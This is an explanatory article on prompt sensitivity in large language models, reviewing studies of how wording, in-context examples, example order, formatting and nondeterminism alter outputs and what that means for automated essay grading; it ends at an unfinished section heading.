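# Prompt sensitivity in large language models: how small changes in wording and context alter outputs, and what this means for grading human documents

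## What a prompt is and what counts as sensitivity to it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: any instructions, examples or background, and the material it has to work on. Since people can put almost any task into words, the same model can translate a sentence, write a program or mark an essay, depending on the prompt. Prompt sensitivity is how much the output changes when someone alters the prompt without changing the task.

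Prompt sensitivity is a fairly new subject because prompting itself is fairly new. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually took a general model and trained it further on many solved examples of each task. GPT-3 could often do a task without this extra training, given a few solved examples in the prompt. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shifted much of the work of specifying a task onto the design of the prompt. Small choices of wording, which developers had not needed to think about before, became part of the specification.

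### From prompt to answer

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the main training task of these models as next-word prediction over Internet text. The "words" are strictly tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, numerals or punctuation marks. A second, much shorter training phase, called instruction tuning, then adjusts the model to respond to requests in ways people prefer.

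*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes how a model produces one token. The model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, adds information about its position, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, each position can draw on the tokens to its left but not those to its right. The list at the last position can therefore carry information from the entire prompt, and the model uses it to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends.

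How the program picks depends on a setting called temperature. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $\tau$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

In an invented case with only two possible tokens, "13" has probability 0.60 and "14" has probability 0.40 at temperature 1. The probability of "13" rises to about 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.55 at temperature 2. At all three temperatures, the program makes a weighted random draw. At temperature zero, it always takes the token with the highest score.

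For a whole answer the probabilities multiply. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, write this as

$$p(y \mid C, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid C, x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the item, $y$ is the answer, made up of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer that the model has already produced. $C$ is the context, which in their paper consists of $k$ solved cases, $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k$. Their example is a translation task written as a single string, with three English words and their German equivalents followed by the word "mountain", all separated by line breaks.

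The model receives the context $C$ and the item $x$ as one string. A person can tell the two apart, but changing a token in either gives the model a new input. Nothing in the formula guarantees that $p(y \mid C, x)$ will stay the same when $C$ changes in a way that a person would call cosmetic. If it does stay the same, that is because training happened to make it so.

Any instruction is part of the same string. Developers try to restore some of the missing structure. For example, *Prompting best practices*, a guide from Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, advises users to wrap instructions, context and input in separate labelled tags. This can help, since a model can learn to treat tagged parts differently, but the tags are tokens too. The wording around a question can also affect the output a good deal. Liu and Chu combined 12 prompt wordings with 500 questions from each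 of several datasets and tested whether the wording or the question explained more of the variation in the model's score for the correct next token. The wording explained more in nine of the eleven models. None of the models had more than four billion parameters, so the result may well not hold for the much larger ones that people would now use for marking.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

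The 12 wordings in that experiment were templates. A template is the fixed text of a prompt with a slot for each new item, for instance "Read the essay below and give it a mark from 0 to 20", followed by a gap for the essay. In-context examples, also called few-shot examples, are solved cases in the prompt that show the model what to do, such as three earlier essays with the marks a teacher gave them. Swapping one good example for another leaves the task the same but changes the evidence the model has about it. Liu, Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy varied with the choice of examples.

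A meaning-preserving change is a change to the prompt that a competent reader would say leaves the task the same. Examples from Liu and Chu's experiments include a synonym for one word, a different word order, a typing error, an extra space, a stray capital letter and a paraphrase. Pecher and colleagues add changes to the separator, the mark that divides one part of a prompt from the next. Before language models existed, psychologists used the term parallel-forms reliability for a similar property of tests. A person should get about the same score on two versions of a test if they contain the same questions worded or presented differently. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) classes the effects of punctuation, spacing and option labels on models as failures of parallel-forms reliability.

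Plenty of dependence on the prompt is what users want, of course. A model that gave the same mark after "assess only the grammar" as after "assess only the argument" would be useless for both. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, compare the model to a calculator. Different numbers should give different results, but if someone types "2+2" after announcing that they really need the answer to be 5, and the display shows 5, the calculator is broken. (Confusingly, they reserve the term "prompt sensitivity" for the appropriate kind of response. Most of the literature uses it for the unwanted kind, and *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), on medical uses, spells this out as change in cases where the model should remain the same.)

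The calculator example makes the border look sharper than it is. In their own prompts, Allen and Peterson asked models to analyse data on hospital mergers, either to "determine the effect" on prices or to "show" that prices rose or did not rise. They consider the objection that a stated aim is legitimate context which a helpful assistant might use, and reply that the aim may shape the presentation of the findings but not the estimates. This seems right for their task, because they had built the true effect into simulated data. It is harder to apply to an essay, because nobody has a true mark to check against.

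Tone raises the same difficulty. Politeness should not affect a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with one correct answer, but studies conflict on whether it does. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very polite with very rude prompts on three models and found mostly small, statistically insignificant effects, with exceptions in philosophy and law. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that tone changed accuracy across four models and that the best tone differed between models. But when someone asks for a letter of condolence, the tone of the request helps show what they want, and a model that ignored it would do worse.

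Changes in emphasis are even harder to classify. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick the most important genes from the results of a laboratory analysis, and two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced different selections from identical data. According to the paper, the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference may have been a reasonable response to a slightly different request. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, counts adding "please" and adding "step by step" as "minor" prompt changes, though many readers would call the second a new instruction.

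No definition will settle these cases, because they depend on readers' judgement, and readers differ. An experimenter can show both prompts to competent people beforehand and ask whether they describe the same task. It also helps if the original prompt describes a task. Pecher and colleagues attribute much of the sensitivity in earlier experiments to prompts that contained no instruction and no list of permitted answers.

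Low sensitivity does not prove quality either. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model that gave generic, template-like answers would look perfectly stable. Similarly, a grader that gave every essay 12 out of 20 would pass any test of prompt sensitivity.

### The same prompt twice

Before anyone can attribute a difference in output to wording, they need to know how much the output varies when the wording stays the same. This run-to-run variation comes mainly from random sampling at temperatures above zero, but it often persists at temperature zero. The usual reference is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and collaborators, published in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. According to *GYROval* (2026), the company ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large model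 and got 80 different texts.

The variation comes from rounding and from the way servers batch prompts. Computers round as they add, so the same numbers summed in a different order can differ in the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different text. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes, servers process a user's prompt in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. The 80 texts became one when the company used software whose results do not depend on the batch.

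*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature zero, exact repeats of a prompt produced distinct texts in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 9% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Slightly altering the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%, and at temperature 0.7 almost every run gave a new text. The figures count any difference in wording, so two different texts could still result in the same mark. Users cannot always reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, can do so too.

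A prompt determines a distribution of answers, and each run is a single draw from it. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much answers varied with the prompt, the model and repetition of the same prompt. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle under 10 prompts, 100 times each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, the model for 41% and repetition for 11%, with the rest due to particular pairings of model and prompt. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% for the prompt, 51% for the model and 34% for repetition. One run per prompt would not have been enough to separate the effect of the prompt from that of repetition.

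Most of the 36%, however, seems to be the useful kind of dependence. Several of the ten prompts contained new instructions, such as one telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and these raised originality. The minor variations, including a rewording and a version with typos, scored about the same as the plain prompt.

In a hypothetical example, a teacher has one model score the same essay five times with each of two wordings, keeping every setting the same. Wording A is "Give this essay a mark from 0 to 20 for the quality of its argument." Wording B is "For the quality of its argument, give this essay a mark from 0 to 20."

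| Invented marks | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 13 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Wording B | 15 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

The prompt did not change within each row, so the differences there, from 12 to 14 and from 14 to 16, are run-to-run variation. The two-mark gap between the means is the estimated effect of wording. Chance could produce such a gap, but only 4 of the 252 ways to divide these ten marks into two groups of five give one that large. All ten marks come from one model, so none of the variation is due to differences between models.

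If the teacher had run each wording only once, the apparent effect could have been anything from zero (14 under both) to four marks (12 against 16). More runs would estimate the two means more precisely, but they would not remove the gap between them. The gap would still be two marks if wording A gave 13 every time and wording B gave 15 every time. *When Stability Fails* reports this pattern in its gene selections, where each prompt gave highly stable results over repeated runs but the two prompts still disagreed. The table does not show whether 13 or 15 is the better mark.

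A student normally receives one mark, from one run of a prompt that somebody else worded. If the pass mark were 14, the invented essay would usually fail under wording A and pass under wording B, although both ask for the same thing.

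## What the papers cited as Liu et al. (2021) found

Writers often cite "Liu et al. (2021)" as a source for such effects, but the citation fits at least three papers on prompting. Pengfei Liu led *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field. Jiachang Liu led *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, which reports experiments on the solved examples in a prompt. Xiao Liu led *GPT understands, too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which appeared as a preprint in March 2021 and was published in a journal in 2024.

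Some bibliographies add letters to tell such papers apart, but the letters change from one bibliography to the next. In the survey's reference list, 2021a is Jiachang Liu's paper, 2021b is Xiao Liu's, and 2021c is a paper on summarisation by a fourth Liu. Xiao Liu's preprint cites Jiachang Liu's paper as plain "Liu et al., 2021". The year can also mislead, because Jiachang Liu and colleagues published their final version at a workshop in May 2022. Giving the title is safest. Only Xiao Liu's paper rewords a prompt and measures the effect, so citing the wrong paper can leave a claim about wording unsupported.

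### The survey's three steps

Pengfei Liu and colleagues wanted a single notation for a rapidly growing literature. They split prompting into three steps and illustrated them with the task of rating a one-line film review, "I love this movie," on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative.

The first step is prompt addition, in which a function turns the input $x$ into a prompt $x' = f_{\text{prompt}}(x)$. The template is "[X] Overall, it was a [Z] movie." The review goes into the slot [X], and [Z] stays empty for now.

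Answer search comes next. The designer fixes a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of permitted answers, in this case "excellent", "good", "OK", "bad" and "horrible". The model computes how probable the whole text is with each of these in the gap, and the program picks an answer $\hat{z}$:

$$\hat{z} = \operatorname{search}_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \; P\big(f_{\text{fill}}(x', z); \theta\big).$$

Here $f_{\text{fill}}(x', z)$ is the prompt with the word $z$ in the gap, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers the model learned in training. "Search" can mean taking the most probable answer or drawing one at random, weighted by probability.

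The last step, answer mapping, turns the chosen word into the output, so that "excellent" becomes "very positive". Several words can map to the same output. In tasks such as translation, the answer is already the output, so this step changes nothing.

The formula scores the whole text, so the words after the gap matter as well as the words before it. For a model that works from left to right, let $a$ be the text before the gap and $b$ the text after it. Then

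$$P(a, z, b) = P(a)\, P(z \mid a)\, P(b \mid a, z).$$

The first factor is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the choice, but the last one can. "Waste" is a likely word after "Overall, it was a", but hardly anyone writes "a waste movie", so having "movie" after the gap makes "waste" a less likely answer. If the designer removed "movie", a change a person would barely notice, and permitted "waste" as an answer, "waste" would become a strong candidate for a bad review.

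The choice of permitted answers also affects the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "good" scores 0.30, "excellent" scores 0.20, and the other three words score lower. The output is then "positive". If the designer also permits "wonderful" as a word for "very positive", and it scores 0.35, the output becomes "very positive", even though the review and template haven't changed. The survey's own mapping is slightly inconsistent, because its five-word list pairs "good" with the second-highest class, while its table of notation treats "good" as a correct answer for a very positive review.

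A prompt for marking essays has the same parts. The template contains the marking instruction, the permitted answers might be the whole numbers from 0 to 20, and the mapping might turn 14 or more into a pass. When a mark changes, it helps to check which of these parts someone altered.

The survey's main statement about sensitivity, in a list of design considerations, is that the choice of prompt has a large effect on both accuracy and which task the model performs. The effect on the task is useful. For example, adding "I felt so" after "I missed the bus today." prompts the model to name an emotion, while putting the labels "English" and "French" around the same sentence prompts it to translate.

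The survey's point about accuracy does concern sensitivity, but Pengfei Liu and colleagues ran no experiment to support it. They counted papers by year, task and method, and otherwise relied on other people's results. For instance, they report Lu and colleagues' finding that the choice of in-context examples could move a model from near the best known accuracy to near random guessing. Lu and colleagues' paper is the better source for that finding.

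The survey comes closest to grading in a short passage on scoring machine translations. Yuan and colleagues used a language model as the scorer and found that adding the phrase "such as" to the translated text made its scores correlate significantly better on German-to-English translations. The phrase has no bearing on translation quality, so this is a striking example of sensitivity in a scoring model. But machines wrote the translations, and the reported correlation covers many texts, so it doesn't show how much the score of any one text changed.

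### Jiachang Liu's paper: which examples to show

Jiachang Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3 at temperature zero, varying the solved examples in the prompt. Their first test used SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews that a model has to classify as positive or negative. With five random sets of examples from the training data, GPT-3's accuracy was 94.6, 95.0, 95.8, 93.9 and 86.9%.

Four of these figures are within two points of each other, so most of the spread comes from one bad draw. The error rate was 13.1% with the worst set and 4.2% with the best, a difference of about 160 errors in a test set of 1,800 sentences. Five draws are too few to tell how often a random set will be that bad.

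The researchers then tested whether they could predict which examples would help. They took questions from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, and used RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to turn each one into a vector, or list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings tend to get vectors that are close together. For each of 100 test questions, the researchers gave GPT-3 either the 10 nearest solved questions or the 10 farthest. It answered 46.0% correctly with the nearest and 31.0% with the farthest. With only 100 questions, the size of the gap is uncertain. A rough 95% interval, assuming the two sets of answers are independent, runs from 2 to 28 points.

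The result led them to a selection method called KATE, which builds a new context for every test item:

1. Use the encoder to turn the test item $x$ into a vector $v$.
2. Do the same for every solved case $x_i$ in the training set, which gives vectors $v_i$.
3. Score the similarity of each case to the test item, either as the negative distance $s_i = -\lVert v - v_i \rVert_2$ or as the cosine of the angle between the vectors, $s_i = \dfrac{v \cdot v_i}{\lVert v \rVert_2 \lVert v_i \rVert_2}$.
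4. Take the $k$ cases with the highest scores and put them, with their answers, into the context.
5. Add the test item at the end and send everything to GPT-3.

In the published version, Jiachang Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a test question about which county Frederick, Maryland, is in. The method retrieves a question about the county of Duluth, Minnesota, rather than one about Olympic medals.

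They tested KATE on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews, using it to pick three examples from SST-2 for each review. Accuracy was 91.99%, compared with an average of 87.95% for random examples, which had a standard deviation of 2.74 points over five repeats. KATE's result is about one and a half standard deviations above the random average, so a lucky random set could well match it. The method's main benefit here may be that it avoids unlucky sets.

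KATE's figure has no ± because the method retrieves the same examples every time, not because GPT-3 had become less sensitive to its examples. Accuracy still depended on how the researchers chose them. With three other versions of the encoder, accuracy on IMDB was 90.20, 90.40 and 93.43%.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-3 was needed by predicting the answer from a vote among the retrieved examples alone. With the first encoder, accuracy fell to 50.20%, about chance. With an encoder trained to classify SST-2 sentences, however, the vote reached 92.46%, and adding GPT-3 improved accuracy by less than a percentage point.

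The gains were larger on the full Natural Questions test set, where accuracy rose from 28.6% with random examples to 41.6% with the best encoder. The abstract describes this rise of 13 percentage points as a 45.5% gain, which is a relative figure. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, KATE with the plain encoder scored 57.5%, against 59.2% for random examples, although the abstract says that the method consistently beat random selection.

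Probably not much of the gain on factual questions is prompt sensitivity in the sense of an unwanted effect. In two of the test questions, the retrieved examples gave GPT-3 useful new information. One question asks which garden served as the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence. The retrieved examples included almost the same question with its answer, the Persian style, and GPT-3 answered correctly. The other question asks where the Dewey decimal system came from. With random examples, GPT-3 named the Library of Congress. KATE retrieved questions about where other things came from, two of which had people as answers, and GPT-3 replied "Melvil Dewey" because the examples had cleared up an ambiguity in the question.

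The SST-2 result is better evidence of a problem. All five sets came at random from the same training data, and a user would have had no obvious reason to prefer one to another. (The order of the examples is a separate matter. On Natural Questions it moved KATE's score by only about a point, but other experiments found far larger effects.)

The standard deviation for random examples on Natural Questions was only 0.3 points, but GPT-3 may still have been sensitive to which examples it was given. The paper describes drawing random examples for each test question. If every question gets its own draw, good and bad draws cancel out over 3,600 questions, so the average can stay almost the same while individual answers change from one repeat to the next. A stable average therefore doesn't assure someone who receives one answer, or one mark, that a repeat would give the same result. On IMDB the researchers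 presumably reused the same examples for many reviews, since separate draws for 25,000 reviews could not have produced a standard deviation anywhere near 2.74.

It is also unclear how far the benefit of choosing examples carries over to other models. Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, trained a program to select examples and improved GPT-2's results by 5.8% on average on tasks the program had not seen. The improvement was small on the smallest GPT-3 model and diminished on larger ones. KATE did help a very large model, but it is a different method, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that the benefit depends on the model and on what the chosen examples contribute.

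### Xiao Liu's paper: one word and 20 points

The best-known result in *GPT understands, too* comes from BERT, an older kind of model, despite the paper's title. BERT fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of the gap, whereas GPT models continue a text from left to right. Xiao Liu and colleagues gave BERT the name of a place and asked for the country, using four templates. The score is the percentage of cases in which BERT's most probable word was correct.

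| Template, with [X] for the place and [Z] for the gap | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| [X] is located in [Z]. | 31.29 |
| [X] is located in which country or state? [Z]. | 19.78 |
| [X] is located in which country? [Z]. | 31.40 |
| [X] is located in which country? In [Z]. | 51.08 |

The last two templates differ only by the word "In", but their scores differ by almost 20 points. A competent reader would take them as the same question, so this pair is a clean example of sensitivity to a meaning-preserving change. The second template is a less fair comparison. The name of a state is a natural way to complete it, but the scoring counts that as wrong, so part of its low score may reflect reasonable answers to a different question.

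The most likely explanation for why "In" helps so much is that it narrows the range of words that fit the gap, though the four scores alone cannot prove this. After "which country?" a text can continue in many ways, for instance with "Yes", "Unknown" or a comment on the question. Only the fourth template combines a question that specifies a country with "In", after which the next word is very likely to be a place or a date. The first template also has "in" before the gap, but it doesn't specify a country, so a city or a region would fit equally well.

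On this reading, BERT may have ranked the right country above all others under the third template and still failed. Suppose it gave "Yes" a probability of 0.12, "France" 0.10, and every other country less. The answer would count as wrong because "Yes" is the top word. Adding "In" could push the probability of "Yes" close to zero and make "France" the top word without changing how BERT ranked the countries. Allowing only country names as answers would test this. If the gap between the two templates nearly disappeared, "In" had mostly helped BERT produce the right kind of answer. If the gap remained, "In" had changed which country BERT ranked first, which would be harder to explain and more worrying.

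A second, less cited comparison in the paper tested how well ALBERT, a relative of BERT, could judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained the model on 32 solved cases with each template. Accuracy was 57.16% when the template asked whether the first sentence agrees with the second, and 51.38% when the two sentences were swapped in that question. A template with the labels "Premise", "Hypothesis" and "Answer" reached 68.59%, and one that ended by asking "true or false?" reached 70.15%. Xiao Liu and colleagues saw no obvious connection between how sensible a template looked to a person and how well it worked.

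They also tried to pick the best template using another 32 solved cases, but could not. The 57.16% template and the 70.15% template both scored 53.12% on those cases. This is unsurprising, since each case is worth about three percentage points, but it makes it hard to choose a prompt by trying a few on a small sample.

Their remedy, P-tuning, stops looking for the right words. It replaces some or all of the vectors that the model makes from the template's tokens with new ones, $h_1, \dots, h_m$, that need not correspond to any word, and adjusts them by training. In simplified form, with $e(x_n)$ for the vectors of the $n$-th solved case and $y_n$ for its correct answer, the training looks for

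$$\min_{h_1, \dots, h_m} \; -\sum_{n} \log P\big(y_n \mid h_1, \dots, h_m, e(x_n)\big).$$

The method searches for vectors that make the correct answers as probable as possible. A word can only be replaced with another word, such as "in" with "at", whereas a vector can be adjusted by a tiny amount in whichever direction improves the result. In the full method, a small additional network produces the vectors so that they can depend on one another, and the designer can keep a few real words, such as "capital", as anchors. The designer can also keep the model's own parameters fixed or train them along with the vectors.

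On the sentence-pair task, P-tuning reached 76.45%, about six points above the best of the four templates. But it needs solved examples and access to the model's internals, which someone using a model through a website does not have. The resulting prompt is also unreadable, which would be a serious drawback if a student asked what instructions a model had used to mark an essay. Results from trained vectors can still be unstable. According to the survey, Li and Liang found with a closely related method that results on small amounts of data depended heavily on the vectors' starting values.

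Later accounts sometimes make this result sound like a property of written prompts in general, though it comes from one model and one kind of fact. *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025), a survey of training methods, describes P-tuning as a fix for prompts whose performance dropped by up to 20% after a single-word change. That figure appears to be the gap of 19.68 percentage points between the third and fourth templates, which is a drop of nearly 39% relative to the higher score.

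### Which paper to cite

Xiao Liu's paper is the right citation for the claim that a small change of wording can change a model's answers, preferably with the words "in BERT" added. Jiachang Liu's paper shows that GPT-3's accuracy depended on which solved cases were in the prompt. It doesn't support claims about rewording an instruction, because the researchers did not reword one. The survey is a good source for the three-step description and for what researchers believed in 2021, but the evidence is in the original experiments it cites.

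None of the three papers tests the grading of documents written by people. In one task, GPT-3 described tables in a sentence. The other tasks have short answers that a program can check against a key, which an essay doesn't have. The papers make it plausible that a grading model's marks depend on its prompt, but they contain no estimate of how much.

The models are also old, all from 2021 or earlier. BERT and ALBERT had to complete a sentence or a short question, and the GPT-3 experiments relied on solved examples to convey the task. These prompts are close to the bare ones that Pecher and colleagues blame for much of the sensitivity in early experiments. The survey also reports a finding by Perez and colleagues that prompts chosen for one model transferred poorly to models of a very different size, which is a reason not to apply its particular numbers to newer models. The word that gained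 BERT 20 points may have no effect on a current model, which could still be sensitive to another word that nobody has tried.

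## Example order, formatting and wording: the main experiments

In Jiachang Liu's experiments on factual questions, reordering the examples changed GPT-3's score by only about a point. Two other groups found in 2021 that reordering the examples could take results on film reviews from good to no better than guessing. Papers still quote those two groups' figures, along with similar ones for formatting and wording, but many of these figures describe the worst case on an old model.

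### The order and labels of the examples

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small, 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four example movie reviews from SST-2, each labelled positive or negative, and tried all 24 orders. They repeated this with ten sets of reviews. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

Changing the order of just two examples could have a large effect on accuracy. When a negative review of a Disney sequel came before a positive review of a quiet independent film, the model classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly. With the order reversed, accuracy was 51.3%, which is what one would expect if the model gave nearly every review the same label.

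Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. One is majority-label bias, a tendency to give the answer that is most common among the examples. If there is only one example, the model often repeats that example's label. On DBPedia, a classification task with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the influence of the more common answer. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although only about half of them were. The bias also affected factual questions, where the model gave the answer from the fourth example 16.1 percentage points more often than it should have, compared with 8.5 points for the first.

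Common-token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that were frequent in its training text. DBPedia has equal numbers of items in each topic, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". This bias does not depend on the examples in the prompt, and it helps explain why replacing a label with a synonym can change the results.

These biases mostly push the probabilities for all items in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a probability above 0.5 of being positive. It could still tell positive reviews from negative ones, and raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 would have brought accuracy to 94%.

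### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the push and removes it. It needs no extra solved examples, only the probabilities that the model gives to the labels:

1. Keep the instruction, the examples and their order, but put an empty input such as "N/A" where the review would go.
2. Record the probability $c_k$ that the model gives to each label $k$. Since "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, any preference must come from the prompt or the model.
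3. For a real review, divide the probability $p_k$ of each label by $c_k$.
4. Choose the label with the largest result:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \frac{p_k}{c_k}.$$

For "N/A" itself, the division gives 1 for every label, so no label has an advantage. In the paper's example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive after seeing one negative and one positive review.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone classifies the same lukewarm review using the same examples in two orders.

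| Invented probability of "Positive" | For "N/A" | For the review | Answer before calibration | Answer after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | 0.70 | 0.60 | Positive | Negative |
| Order B | 0.35 | 0.25 | Negative | Negative |

Under order A, "Positive" gets 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 and "Negative" gets 0.40/0.30 = 1.33, so the answer changes to negative. Under order B, the results are 0.71 and 1.15, and the answer stays negative. With two labels, the method moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to $c$, the probability of "Positive" for "N/A". If $p$ is the probability of "Positive" for the review, the review counts as positive only if $p/c > (1-p)/(1-c)$, which simplifies to $p > c$.

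Calibration works perfectly only if changing the order moves every item about as much as it moves "N/A". If order B had given the review 0.40 instead of 0.25, the two orders would still disagree after calibration. In practice, the method improved accuracy more than stability. With four examples from SST-2, the small GPT-3's average accuracy rose from 59.1% to 79.9%, while the standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 10.2 to 7.8 points.

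The result also depends on the choice of empty input. In a test with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the empty input was "the," and 79.4% when it was "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs to reduce this problem. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes two later variants. One replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, and the other estimates the bias from a batch of real items. According to the survey, the estimate can go wrong when the items have several sentences.

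Essays would pose a further problem, because "N/A" is neutral as a film review but deserves the lowest mark as an essay. A grader that assigned every mark the same probability for it would be miscalibrated.

### Good orders do not carry over

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment on six models, from a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. Size helped on some tasks. On SST-2, the largest model averaged 93.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, it averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Because of the cost, the researchers tested this model on only 12 orders of each of two sets of examples.

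In these experiments, no order was good in general. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. When all 24 orders were ranked by accuracy, the rankings for the small and the full GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05, so knowing the best order for one was practically no help with the other. The pattern of labels, such as two positives followed by two negatives, did not predict success across models either. Calibration raised accuracy here too, but the differences between orders remained large.

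Most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly everything the same label, and Lu and colleagues used this to pick better ones without any further solved examples. They had the model write artificial test items, classified these under every order, and computed the entropy of the resulting labels,

$$-\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of items that received label $v$. An order that labels everything positive scores 0, and one that splits the items evenly between two labels scores 0.69, the maximum. Choosing high-scoring orders improved results by 13% on average, in relative terms. The approach suits tasks in which the labels are about equally common. If nine essays in ten deserved a pass, it would tend to favour an order that failed too many.

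More recent models vary much less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and tried ten orders of each. Changing the order produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, nearly as much as the 2.3 points from changing the examples. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders would differ by about six points.

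GPT-5 nano's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across orders, more than that of most of the open models. Each combination of set and order has a single accuracy figure, so some of this spread may be run-to-run variation. Li and colleagues also confirmed that good orders are specific to a task. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another.

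### Separators, capitals and spacing

The most frequently quoted figure for formatting is a gap of 76 percentage points, reported by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a program called FormatSpread to search for the best and worst ways to lay out a prompt.

A typical layout in their study is "Passage: [text] || Answer: [text]". The program can change the capitals in "Passage", the colon and space after it, the bars between the two fields, and the numbering of any options, for example from (A) to [A] or to Roman numerals. It never changes the words, and the researchers kept the examples and their order fixed. An equivalent layout might have "PASSAGE - [text]" on one line and "ANSWER - [text]" on the next.

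There are far too many layouts to test each one on a full set of questions, so FormatSpread treats the search like a choice between slot machines with unknown odds:

1. Draw a number of layouts at random.
2. For each, keep a probability distribution over its true accuracy, based on the answers so far.
3. Draw one value from each distribution, and test the layout with the highest value on another small batch of questions.
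4. Update that layout's distribution and repeat until half of the budget is gone.
5. Spend the other half in the same way, but pick the lowest value each time.

The search soon stops testing layouts that look mediocre and runs most of its tests on the candidates for best and worst. The spread is the difference in score between the best and worst layouts.

Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The 76 points are the largest spread they found, on LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023. The median over models and tasks was 7.5 points. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they searched 320 layouts and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. They counted the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's answer. The spreads were even larger when the output had to match the correct answer exactly, which suggests that the scoring method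 can inflate such figures.

A median of seven points can still change which model looks better. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B. When one led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found even greater differences between models. He put the same questions into five "wrappers", which asked for the answer in different forms, such as plain text or JSON (a data format that programs can read). Averaged over seven tasks, the spread in scores across wrappers was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 for Phi-4, a much smaller model from Microsoft. But Phi-4's spread is a poor measure of how well it understood the questions, because under the JSON wrapper it usually put its answer inside a code block. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of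 its answers under that wrapper and counted the rest as wrong.

### The character between the examples

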